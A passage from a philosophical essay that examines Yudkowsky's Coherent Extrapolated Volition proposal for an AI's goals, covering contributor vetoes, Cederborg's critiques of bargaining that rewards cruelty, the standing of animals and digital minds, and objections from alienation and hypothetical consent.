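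Looking at the result is risky. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, inspect the future it would bring about, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They might then cancel a world better than their own, but if they refused to look, they might miss an error that turns everything into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

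Even here, fairness isn't absolute. After setting the limit, Yudkowsky adds that it might be better to keep trying, despite accusations of gerrymandering, than to let humanity perish. So he would accept some unfairness to prevent extinction, but he wouldn't steer towards a future merely because he preferred it. That looks more like a limit on how programmers may pursue a good result than like indifference to the result.

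### A veto for the people who built it

Arbital has a harsher version of the 80% case, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would let people own artificial minds as slaves. They enjoy the prospect so much that even a strong minority can't outweigh them. The people sponsoring the AI belong to the other 10%.

Arbital argues that the sponsors' reasons for giving up control all fail in this case. They wanted to be fair to the 90%, but they should also be fair to the slaves. They didn't want to betray their supporters, but the 90% never supported the project. They hoped to defer to a wiser process, but this one isn't wiser by their standards.

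Arbital therefore proposes a series of checks:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can only accept or reject the first result, and should reject it only if it is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
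4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

Someone whose selfish side is left out of the second extrapolation has little ground for complaint, because if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the contributors may leave that side out without regard for him. Arbital adds that if the contributors would regret having built the AI, "fairness doesn't oblige us to run it".

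This gives the outside standard a formal place, and the standard belongs to the contributors. It's hard to reconcile with an equal vote for everyone, although a veto gives the contributors much less power than a vote on the details would. The filter in the third step is also less moral than it looks. A man might be considerate towards every human being but regard artificial minds as tools. If "other people" means human beings, he passes the filter even if he keeps artificial minds as slaves. The filter stops him only if the programmers have already decided that those minds are people.

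The contributors' veto also relies on extrapolation, so it may fail for the same reasons as the process it is meant to check. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), an essay by Thomas Cederborg, describes a case in which the programmers are confused about what a human mind is, and the AI extrapolates something that only resembles the judge. This being understands that it isn't human and feels that it has no business vetoing a human project, so it lets through a plan that the real judge would have objected to if she had understood it. An off switch may prevent a disaster, but having one doesn't show that an AI's goal is good, since, as Cederborg notes, one could also fit a switch to an AI designed to maximize suffering.

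### People who want others to suffer

The selfish majority don't care whether other minds suffer. Cederborg worries more about people who want other minds to suffer, because a very small number of them could do great harm under one way of combining wishes.

Arbital suggests a method that Nick Bostrom devised for someone unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each extrapolated person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates bargain as if one of them, chosen at random, would get their way if they failed to agree. The AI never holds this lottery, but the prospect of it gives large groups a reason to make concessions to small ones.

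Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), showed that it also rewards cruelty. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. For the other 99%, a wonderful future is worth +1, nothing at all is worth 0, and the hell that the fanatics want is worth −100. If there is no deal, the 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

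The majority would therefore do slightly better to let the fanatics have every star and planet in return for being left alone. If the AI can devise a hell worth −1,000, the majority's expected value is about −9, and they would accept a guaranteed and fairly dreadful punishment to avoid the risk. These are the worst deals the majority would take, and they might bargain for something better. But the fanatics will want something in return for giving up their chance, and the crueller their wishes, the more the majority would give them to hold back.

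In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start from the imaginary lottery. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

But the lottery was meant to prevent outcomes like the one Cederborg describes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chooses the option that beats every other in a straight vote will do this, however little the majority care about it. Real majorities seldom go so far, partly because persecution can start a civil war, but a superintelligent AI could remove that risk.

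Yudkowsky's coherence rules would protect the 49%, who care far more about the matter. But the rules require the AI to compare how strongly people feel, and a scale that seems fair can give one person enormous power. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales everyone's ratings of possible futures to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, and then adds them up. Suppose Bob thinks one future is perfect and all the others are worthless, while everyone else finds half of the futures excellent and half terrible. If there are *n* futures and the AI sets each person's variance to 1, Bob's rating of his favourite is about √*n* higher than his rating of any other future, while everyone else's best and worst ratings differ by only 2. With 10²² futures, Bob outvotes fifty billion people.

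One reader of Cederborg's first essay doubted that fanatics would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and people who preach eternal torture are probably confused and would give it up on reflection. Cederborg had already suggested a less obvious kind of fanatic. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals, and nobody can tell them apart. Todd hates suffering. Jeff wants people to have the correct morality, and assumes that they will once they know the facts. When he learns that many fully informed people would still eat meat, he wants the AI to punish them. In the imaginary parliament, Jeff would have more influence than a crowd of Todds. This seems a good answer to the claim that reflection makes everyone kinder, since reflection makes Jeff want to punish people. The reader may still be right that such people are rare. That would limit the damage, but wanting to harm others would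 still give a person more influence.

Such a settlement fails even on the readings most tolerant of bad results. The rules are equal in the sense that everyone has the same chance in the lottery, but they help people in proportion to the harm they wish on others. It's also hard to call the settlement humanity's choice, because 99% of humanity agreed to it under a threat that the rules created.

Cederborg proposes that the AI count a wish about Eve only if the wish expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. The same would apply to everyone else whose wishes the AI extrapolates. He thinks any AI that simply does what a group wants is dangerous to Eve, because billions of other people decide its goals for her. An AI that followed his rule would no longer simply do what a group wants, so his proposal amounts to replacing CEV.

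The rule would give the 20% a lot of protection, since the majority could hardly describe excluding them as concern for them. It doesn't directly protect minds that don't exist yet, because it covers only people who are already in the extrapolation. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests forbidding any outcome that contains someone who doesn't consent to be there. That would cover the tortured minds, although the only way out it guarantees them is suicide.

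### Animals, future people and digital minds

CEV starts with living humans, so animals, people not yet born, and digital minds (programs that can feel) affect the result only to the extent that living humans care about them.

The case for including every being that can feel begins with a comparison between leaving out animals and leaving out women. If the programmers extrapolated only men's wishes, women might still do well, since men who had thought everything through might care about them a great deal. Hardly anyone would accept this as a reason to leave women out. Animals have even more to fear from being left out, because humans already keep enormous numbers of them in miserable conditions on factory farms, largely for the pleasure of eating them.

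The future could be worse, because people might carry wildlife to other planets, along with its hunger and disease, or run vast numbers of simulated minds for research or amusement. Digital minds would be easy to copy and might have no way to show that they were suffering. On this argument, even a small chance that extrapolated humanity wouldn't care about such suffering is too large.

Arbital argues that extrapolated humanity can be trusted to widen the vote if it should, and warns that nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. The animals might outvote us and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Supporters of a wider vote can answer that the victims would be voting too, and that few wishes are as strong as the wish not to be in agony. But this answer works only if the AI gives enough weight to strong feelings, and the trouble with Bob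 shows how hard it is to do that safely.

Arbital also argues that animals don't need votes of their own. Few people would gain much by hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This is quite a reasonable hope for cows, but it's less reassuring for digital minds if the majority enjoys owning them, as in the slavery case.

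Activists would have to use some of their influence to protect animals, leaving less for everything else they care about. Arbital calls this fair because other people may not share their concern. It is fair among human beings, but if animals are entitled to have their own interests counted, it is like denying women the vote and telling their friends to use their own votes on women's behalf.

Arbital also makes the stronger claim that if extrapolated humanity doesn't decide to include mammals, including them wasn't right. This equates what is right with what extrapolated humanity chooses, which is hard to reconcile with the same page's discussion of selfish majorities. In that discussion, 90% of extrapolated humanity choose slavery and the sponsors may reject the result. If the sponsors can be right about slavery when extrapolated humanity is wrong, a vegan could likewise be right about mammals.

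Arbital's treatment of the dead suggests another motive, which is to prevent a fight among the living. It leaves out the wishes of the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good, even though Good contributed to the project and neither man's wishes would be especially alien. Humanity can include them later if it wants to, and meanwhile Szilard won't "rise from the grave and rebuke us". People who haven't been born can't rebuke anyone either. Preventing a fight is a sensible aim, but it gives the dead and the unborn no reason to think the arrangement fair.

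If the AI counted every mind that would exist as a result of its actions, it could create trillions of minds that wanted something trivial and then satisfy them. It would be safer to count each mind only once it exists. If the selfish 80% then had a trillion new minds created and tortured, those minds could outvote them and stop the torture, but a thousand new minds would have too few votes to make much difference.

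But the 80% could also repeal this rule before they created anyone, so a wider vote protects future minds only if the first voters keep it or the programmers make it permanent. Yudkowsky refuses to give that permanence even to rights he is fairly sure of.

### Cases and verdicts

The table assumes that the AI predicts everyone correctly. For the moral reading, it also assumes that torture, slavery and the exclusion of the 20% are wrong.

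| Case | Welfare | Moral | Procedural | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% permit the torture of new minds | Failure if new minds count | Failure | Fair to voters, but the victims had no vote | Humanity's choice |
| 80% exclude the other 20% | Depends how they treat the 20% | Failure | Fair at first, then unfair | Part of humanity chooses for the rest |
| 80% make the 20% selfish | Possibly no failure | Failure, even if all now agree | Equal votes, but tampered voters | Failure, as the 20% didn't choose |
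| 1% gain power by wanting others hurt | Failure | Failure | Failure, despite equal chances | Failure, as the rules created the threat |
| Programmers ban torture permanently | Success if it protects people | Success | Unfair to those who disagree | Failure, as programmers chose |
| Contributors veto slavery | Success if slaves count | Success | Doubtful, as contributors have extra power | Failure, as they override humanity |
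| Humans never give animals a say | Failure if animals count and suffer | Failure if animals deserve a say | Fair among humans only | Humanity's choice |

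## Whether objections from alienation and authority apply to each reading

When a majority permits slavery or torture, the victims suffer because of what other people want. A person could also object to an AI that acted on her own extrapolated volition. Suppose the AI predicts that, after fifty years of study, Ruth would want to give up her garden for a branch of mathematics that nobody has invented yet. It arranges her life accordingly, and she hates the result. She might complain that the mathematics does her no good because she doesn't care about it, an objection philosophers call alienation. She might also complain that the choice was hers to make, which would still be a valid complaint even if she came to love the mathematics.

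Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) wouldn't act on Ruth's wish alone, but billions of people could be in her position. If all their extrapolated selves wanted the mathematics, the AI would find strong agreement even though nobody alive would like the result.

### Ruth's garden and the chocolate-hater

Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from Railton's 1986 remark that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Anything else, Railton said, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The remark is about a person's own good, since Railton leaves moral value aside in *Facts and values* (reprinted in 2003).

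CEV meets the condition about being rational and aware more easily, since the extrapolated Ruth is as rational and aware as anyone could be, and she loves the mathematics. But Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the wishes of such a self matter to the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self must be able to feel for them to grasp how much this hurts them. The actual woman can't feel for them, so she may not be moved when that self wants her to keep quiet. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

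Rosati allows some idealization. She asks what a person would care about if they were free of emotional distress and had the information available to them. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know.

How far Rosati's complaint applies depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance. At short distance, Ruth has little ground for it, and neither does Fred when he is told where the diamond is. At medium distance, Ruth could at least come to agree with the extrapolated wish. At long distance, the wish makes no sense to her, so the complaint applies in full.

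Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count among her motives. CEV already allows for this, since it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were.

Some philosophers reject or weaken the requirement behind the objection. Rosati gives five arguments that something can benefit a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and Sarch (2010) finds that none of them succeeds. Fanciullo rejects the common version of the requirement, which says that a person must value the very thing that benefits her. Babies, cats and dogs probably can't value anything in that sense, yet a baby's health is surely good for it. Fanciullo also imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating,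 dancing and reading but places no value on enjoyment. Her life still seems better than one spent staring at a wall. Fanciullo therefore requires only that a person have some positive feeling in connection with what benefits her.

Ruth's case fails even this weaker test, because she gets nothing from the mathematics. If CEV aims at each person's good, it has failed her. A defender of the welfare reading could use Railton's method to ask what the extrapolated Ruth would want for the actual Ruth. The extrapolated Ruth knows how much the garden means to the actual Ruth, so she might well leave it alone. This deals with the simplest cases, but only if the extrapolated Ruth still cares about the actual Ruth on the actual Ruth's own terms. She might instead pity the actual Ruth and want somebody to turn her into a mathematician.

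The philosopher David Sobel worried that an idealized self, used to near-perfect experiences, might think the ordinary person better off dead. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky answers that such a self would be treating ordinary life as a loss compared with its own. People typically feel losses two to two and a half times as strongly as gains, and experimenters can exploit this to make their preferences circular. An AI would have to remove this inconsistency anyway, and it could then judge improvements by how the actual person would experience them. Another commenter thinks the idealized self would instead recommend raising the ordinary person to its own level, in which case Ruth would live but still lose her garden.

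### One adviser for every possible life

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser could exist. Norlin contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, with choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness, which means choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

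Velleman raises a similar difficulty about facts in his article on Brandt. A surgeon can accurately describe the same operation to a patient as cutting her open or as mending her heart. The two descriptions may affect her differently, so telling an AI to make her vividly aware of the facts doesn't settle which state of mind it should produce.

The order of experiences can matter as much as the order of arguments. Suppose most people who spend a year in a certain monastery come out devout, most who spend a year at a certain medical school come out as atheists, and people who do both usually keep the view they form first. A fully informed Ruth should know what both years are like, but her final view depends on where the AI sends her first. The AI could erase her memory of the first year before the second, but then she couldn't compare them.

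Yudkowsky replies that a person needn't live a life, even in simulation, to judge it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the possible life by his present values, including his present concern that his later desires be satisfied. This also keeps the judge closer to the actual person, but it gives present values more power to block whatever would correct them. A slaveholder, for example, might say that abolitionist books would corrupt his values as heroin would. Yudkowsky admits that he has mostly moved Sobel's problem into the problem of how to construct a volition.

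He would use something like Bostrom's parliament of delegates to handle the remaining disagreement among a person's possible selves. One commenter asks why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody regards it as a final answer between people. This is a good question because a possible self could behave like Cederborg's fanatics. If one of Ruth's possible selves despised the others, it could demand concessions in return for not making them miserable.

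Often, though, the AI won't need a single ideal Ruth, since hardly any of her possible selves would want her house to burn down.

### Why charge the watch?

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should improve those desires first. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) repeats Enoch's comparison with a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may not show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if desires make things good, it's hard to see how an idealized desire could be more accurate than an ordinary one.

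Sobel replies that a desire should at least respond to what its object is really like. Ice-cream testers cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. They do this to make sure that people are reacting to the ice cream, and they needn't believe that one flavour is truly the best. Enoch wasn't satisfied, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

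Sobel's answer gives a good reason for the first part of Yudkowsky's definition, in which people know more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged and then learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The new desire is plainly an improvement, because the old one was really about the accused.

But reducing Fred's hatred doesn't teach him anything about what Steve's death would be like. Yudkowsky can justify that change by pointing out that Fred wants it. Having people grow up together is harder to justify when part of the reason is that it makes them nicer. That resembles giving the tasters a toothpaste that improves vanilla. Making people nicer makes sense if it brings them closer to a correct answer, or if they want to become nicer, but it doesn't show them what they are choosing.

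The reading on which CEV aims at what is right has the easiest reply to Enoch's demand for a reason to idealize, at least if extrapolation is a way of finding a standard that already exists. Extrapolation then makes people's judgments a better guide to that standard, as charging a watch makes it a better guide to the time. On the welfare reading, Sobel's reason for idealizing is the most natural one. It also suits the second-order reading, because people choosing a target for a superintelligence ought to know what they are choosing. Fairness alone gives no reason to idealize anyone, since the AI could count people's actual wishes equally. Yudkowsky takes his reason from the story of the al-Qaeda programmers, in which each side wants the other to escape its errors.

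### Moral reasons that leave people cold

Alienation is a weaker objection if the AI is trying to do what is right. A man may feel nothing for people starving in another country, but it would still be right for him to send them food. If he objected that he didn't care about them, we would think the fault was his.

Yudkowsky can't dismiss the protest so easily, because he defines rightness partly by the arguments that would sway the speaker. *The Meaning of Right* describes a great light in the sky that people would still have to decide whether to follow, and Ruth could treat her extrapolated self the same way. If that self has concepts she can't form and says that the mathematics matters more than anything she loves, she may wonder how it differs from the light.

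Yudkowsky would presumably answer that this self developed from Ruth herself, through arguments that she would accept. That is a good answer at medium distance. A slaveholder who would free his slaves after years of honest argument already has the values that would persuade him, even if the idea doesn't appeal to him today. At long distance, Ruth may need a different brain to follow the argument. It is then hard to say that the argument would persuade *her*, and she can reasonably ask whether the new mind is an improved Ruth or a replacement.

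A person who can't follow a proof may still be wrong about the theorem, because mathematicians have a standard for proofs that doesn't depend on her. But on Yudkowsky's theory, what counts as a moral argument depends on values Ruth already has, and those values may give no verdict on steps she can't understand. So the objection returns in a limited form. What is right needn't attract her now, but there has to be some route to it that she would recognize as learning. A theory on which moral truths are independent of human minds doesn't require such a route.

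### Agreement by people who never agreed

If CEV aims at a fair settlement, the AI's makers can defend the mathematics without claiming that it is good for Ruth. They can say that the AI treated everyone's extrapolated wishes alike and found agreement, but Ruth will reply that she never agreed to anything.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts with cases where hypothetical consent does seem to matter. In one, a doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient who would have consented if awake. In another, a passer-by physically stops a stranger from crossing an unstable bridge, because they share no language and there is no time to find an interpreter. The stranger objects, but he wouldn't if he knew the bridge was unstable.

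Enoch sets out two difficulties with hypothetical consent. Consent makes a difference because a person uses her power to permit something, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it. Water that would have been available in other circumstances doesn't help a thirsty person. Enoch adapts Ronald Dworkin's criticism of Rawls to state the worry that hypothetical consent "is no consent at all".

The other difficulty is that the consent the patient would have given seems to add nothing. She would have agreed because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, and those facts already give the doctor a reason to treat her.

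The procedural reading has trouble explaining how agreement could justify a plan. If extrapolated people agree to a plan because it would help everyone, or because it is right, that reason seems to justify the plan. Their agreement is then only evidence that the reason holds, and the procedural reading turns into one of the other two. A defender could answer that it still matters that the AI gave nobody's wishes extra weight. That's true, but it only defends how the AI counted the wishes, and doesn't show that anyone consented.

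Enoch distinguishes nonalienation, which is roughly whether what happens to a person fits her deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is whether she has the final say. He thinks hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty.

Even nonalienation depends heavily on which hypothetical version of a person we ask. Suppose the unconscious patient's religion forbids blood transfusions. She would refuse one if she were awake, but after ten years of study she might lose her faith and accept. A doctor who relied on the second prediction would save her life by disregarding what she cares about most. CEV's position becomes more like this doctor's the further it extrapolates from people as they are now.

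The AI might not even predict what each person would say. Yudkowsky would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation took account of his choices, because it would give him a sense of taking part. But he doubts that CEV needs to do this, and suggests that a very rough model of present-day people might be enough to get some things right. In that case Ruth hasn't agreed even hypothetically, because the AI has only estimated what people in general would say.

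### Ordering the fish and making the vows

The objection from authority most threatens the second-order reading, because that reading's special attraction is that humanity chooses its own future. A woman who knows that her husband always has the fish may order it for him when he is late for dinner. However well she knows him, though, she can't cast his vote or make his wedding vows. Choosing a superintelligence's purpose seems more like making a vow than ordering a meal.

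The comparison also suggests a limit on what prediction could achieve. Rosati mentions people who have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. If someone's values don't yet favour either, she may settle what she values partly by choosing. An AI that examined her beforehand would find several people she might become, but no fact about which one she really is.

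Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He wants the AI to wait where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made, and he warns that consulting our volitions can't give us answers if it is the only method we have. On the second-order reading, the AI should therefore decide as little as possible before actual people can decide for themselves. It would still have to decide some things, since someone dying of cancer can't wait for humanity to agree on how to make decisions. The alienation objection also applies in part to this reading, because extrapolated humanity might choose a target that actual people find senseless.

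### The genie's exemption

Yudkowsky says friends should let the matter drop when someone still disagrees, a rule that would protect Ruth. He adds that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following her volition while she protests. He mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognizes.

He doesn't apply the rule to a superintelligence: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." The rule exists because human helpers predict badly and meddle, so it makes sense to relax it for an AI that does neither. But Ruth can object without thinking the AI has made a mistake, since she can accept that she would love the mathematics in fifty years and still want to keep her garden.

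### Cheesecake

His better protection is to give distant selves more power to forbid than to command. For example, if they had a baffling love of cheesecake, they could prevent cheesecakes from being destroyed but could not fill anyone's life with them.

Yudkowsky doesn't say how large the difference should be, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the far-future wish has a strength of 100, reduced to 80 because Yudkowsky gives it only an 80% chance of existing. Because the wish is so distant, the AI divides this 80 by 100 if the wish is a command and by 4 if it is a warning, so the command counts for 0.8 and the warning for 20. If people's present wish to eat what they like counts for 5, it outweighs the command. If somebody's wish to rid the world of cheesecake also counts for 5, the warning outweighs it.

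This seems sensible, because wrongly obeying a warning often does little harm, while wrongly ignoring one may do permanent damage. It also leaves people to live mostly as they like. But a warning isn't always less intrusive than a command. A strict ban on destruction would forbid eating cheesecake, since eating a cheesecake destroys it. And if far-future selves agreed with Benatar that people should stop having children, they could express this as a warning, which would change the world far more than a ban on eating cheesecake.

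Yudkowsky partly answers this, because the agreement he requires also depends on how many possible futures a wish would rule out. Futures with no cheesecake anywhere are a small share of those possible, so a few distant voices could be enough to prevent them. A ban on having children would rule out nearly every future that people hope for, so it should need far more support.

The extra discount on commands is easiest to explain as a response to alienation. If the AI's only aim were to find out what is right, it would discount distant wishes because they are unreliable, not because they are hard to explain. Distance, as Yudkowsky defines it, measures both. On the welfare reading, a life full of cheesecake might be good for people who enjoy cheesecake, even if they have no idea why it matters. Fanciullo's test would allow this, because it requires only some positive feeling. If they feel nothing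 positive about the cake, their far-future selves' enthusiasm for it wouldn't satisfy the test.

Yudkowsky later moved these rules out of the first procedure, which weakens the protection when it matters most. A sample rule in his answers to questions still mentions "long-distance vetoes", though. He also says he could imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody can comprehend, but only for a reason that people can understand. "Otherwise," he writes, "it is hard for me to remember why I care." Many people trust a surgeon on similar terms, because they can understand why she deserves trust even if they can't follow the operation. But in his plan, the AI consults medium-distance volitions about whether to trust the distant ones, and Ruth would accept their reasons only after a long education that she hasn't had.

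### Helping without arguing

Yudkowsky guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, which is a reason for it not to give Ruth that education. He wants humanity to invent its own philosophies. If people always took their views from their extrapolated volitions, they would stop developing views of their own to extrapolate.

This is a good reason for the AI not to become everybody's moral tutor, but it also means that people may have to live with the results of arguments they never hear. If the AI forbids something Ruth wants to do, for a reason that would be obvious to her after ten years of study, and doesn't explain why, she knows only that it is forbidden. Yudkowsky would like the rules of the resulting world to be few and easy to understand, so she could at least learn what she may do, even if she doesn't learn the reasons.

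Perhaps the AI could explain itself when asked, as a doctor does. But a very persuasive AI might then talk people into anything, as Yudkowsky rightly worries. The less the AI does beyond emergency first aid, the less this matters, because someone whose cancer has been cured doesn't need much of an explanation.

### When the votes start to count

Yudkowsky hopes that direct voting will gradually replace the AI's predictions as people's decisions come to match their volitions. A person's present decision counts for something from the start, but the AI may give more weight to a prediction that she will regret it. He imagines that CEV would give humanity time to grow up.

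Direct voting is the 2004 essay's best answer to the complaint about authority, because actual people eventually get the final say. But the AI might count their votes only when it already agrees with them. A father who lets his daughter choose her bedtime only once she reliably chooses nine o'clock has given her little choice. He gives her more if he lets her choose midnight once she has shown that she understands what being tired is like. Direct voting needs a similar test, one that people can pass by understanding the question, whatever answer they give.

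Yudkowsky doesn't describe such a test, and under CEV the AI would work out when people were ready. A fixed date would be simpler, but the programmers would have to choose it, and people might not be ready by then.

Samantha Atkins, one of his questioners, objected that CEV would solve humanity's problems from outside. He replied that, for the period before voting, people could assign moral responsibility for the fix to the Singularity Institute and its donors. He would call this humanity solving its own problems, though "on a highly abstract level", since the programmers and donors are human but nobody else would have done anything. Responsibility for a particular decision is also hard to assign, because perhaps no individual ever intended it.

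### Power without authority

Yudkowsky has a further reply to Ruth, which is that she needn't obey a CEV or believe it. He says it has no moral authority, and he wouldn't feel the slightest obligation to change his own opinions if it disagreed with him. (In the same answer, he calls arguing with one's extrapolated volition silly and harmful, which makes disagreement sound less welcome.)

This deals with the fear that people would worship the AI, but it does little to address the fear that the AI would run their lives. When engineers flood a valley to build a dam, the villagers have to leave whether or not they agree that the dam is a good idea. The AI would have even more power, since Yudkowsky imagines it setting background rules that, like laws of nature, nobody could disobey.

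He could answer that we already live under rules we didn't choose. Nobody consented to growing old and losing neurons, and he would happily replace that rule with a better one. If people have to live under such rules, rules based on their extrapolated wishes seem better than rules that take no account of them. This is a strong argument for curing diseases. But we don't hold anyone responsible for ageing, whereas somebody would be responsible for building the AI, and Ruth can reasonably ask them to justify what it does to her.

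They might offer her an exemption, such as a place where she can garden and grow old under the previous rules. Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated volition decide whether such places exist. Her exemption would then depend on what billions of extrapolated people would want, and she couldn't appeal to them because they don't exist.
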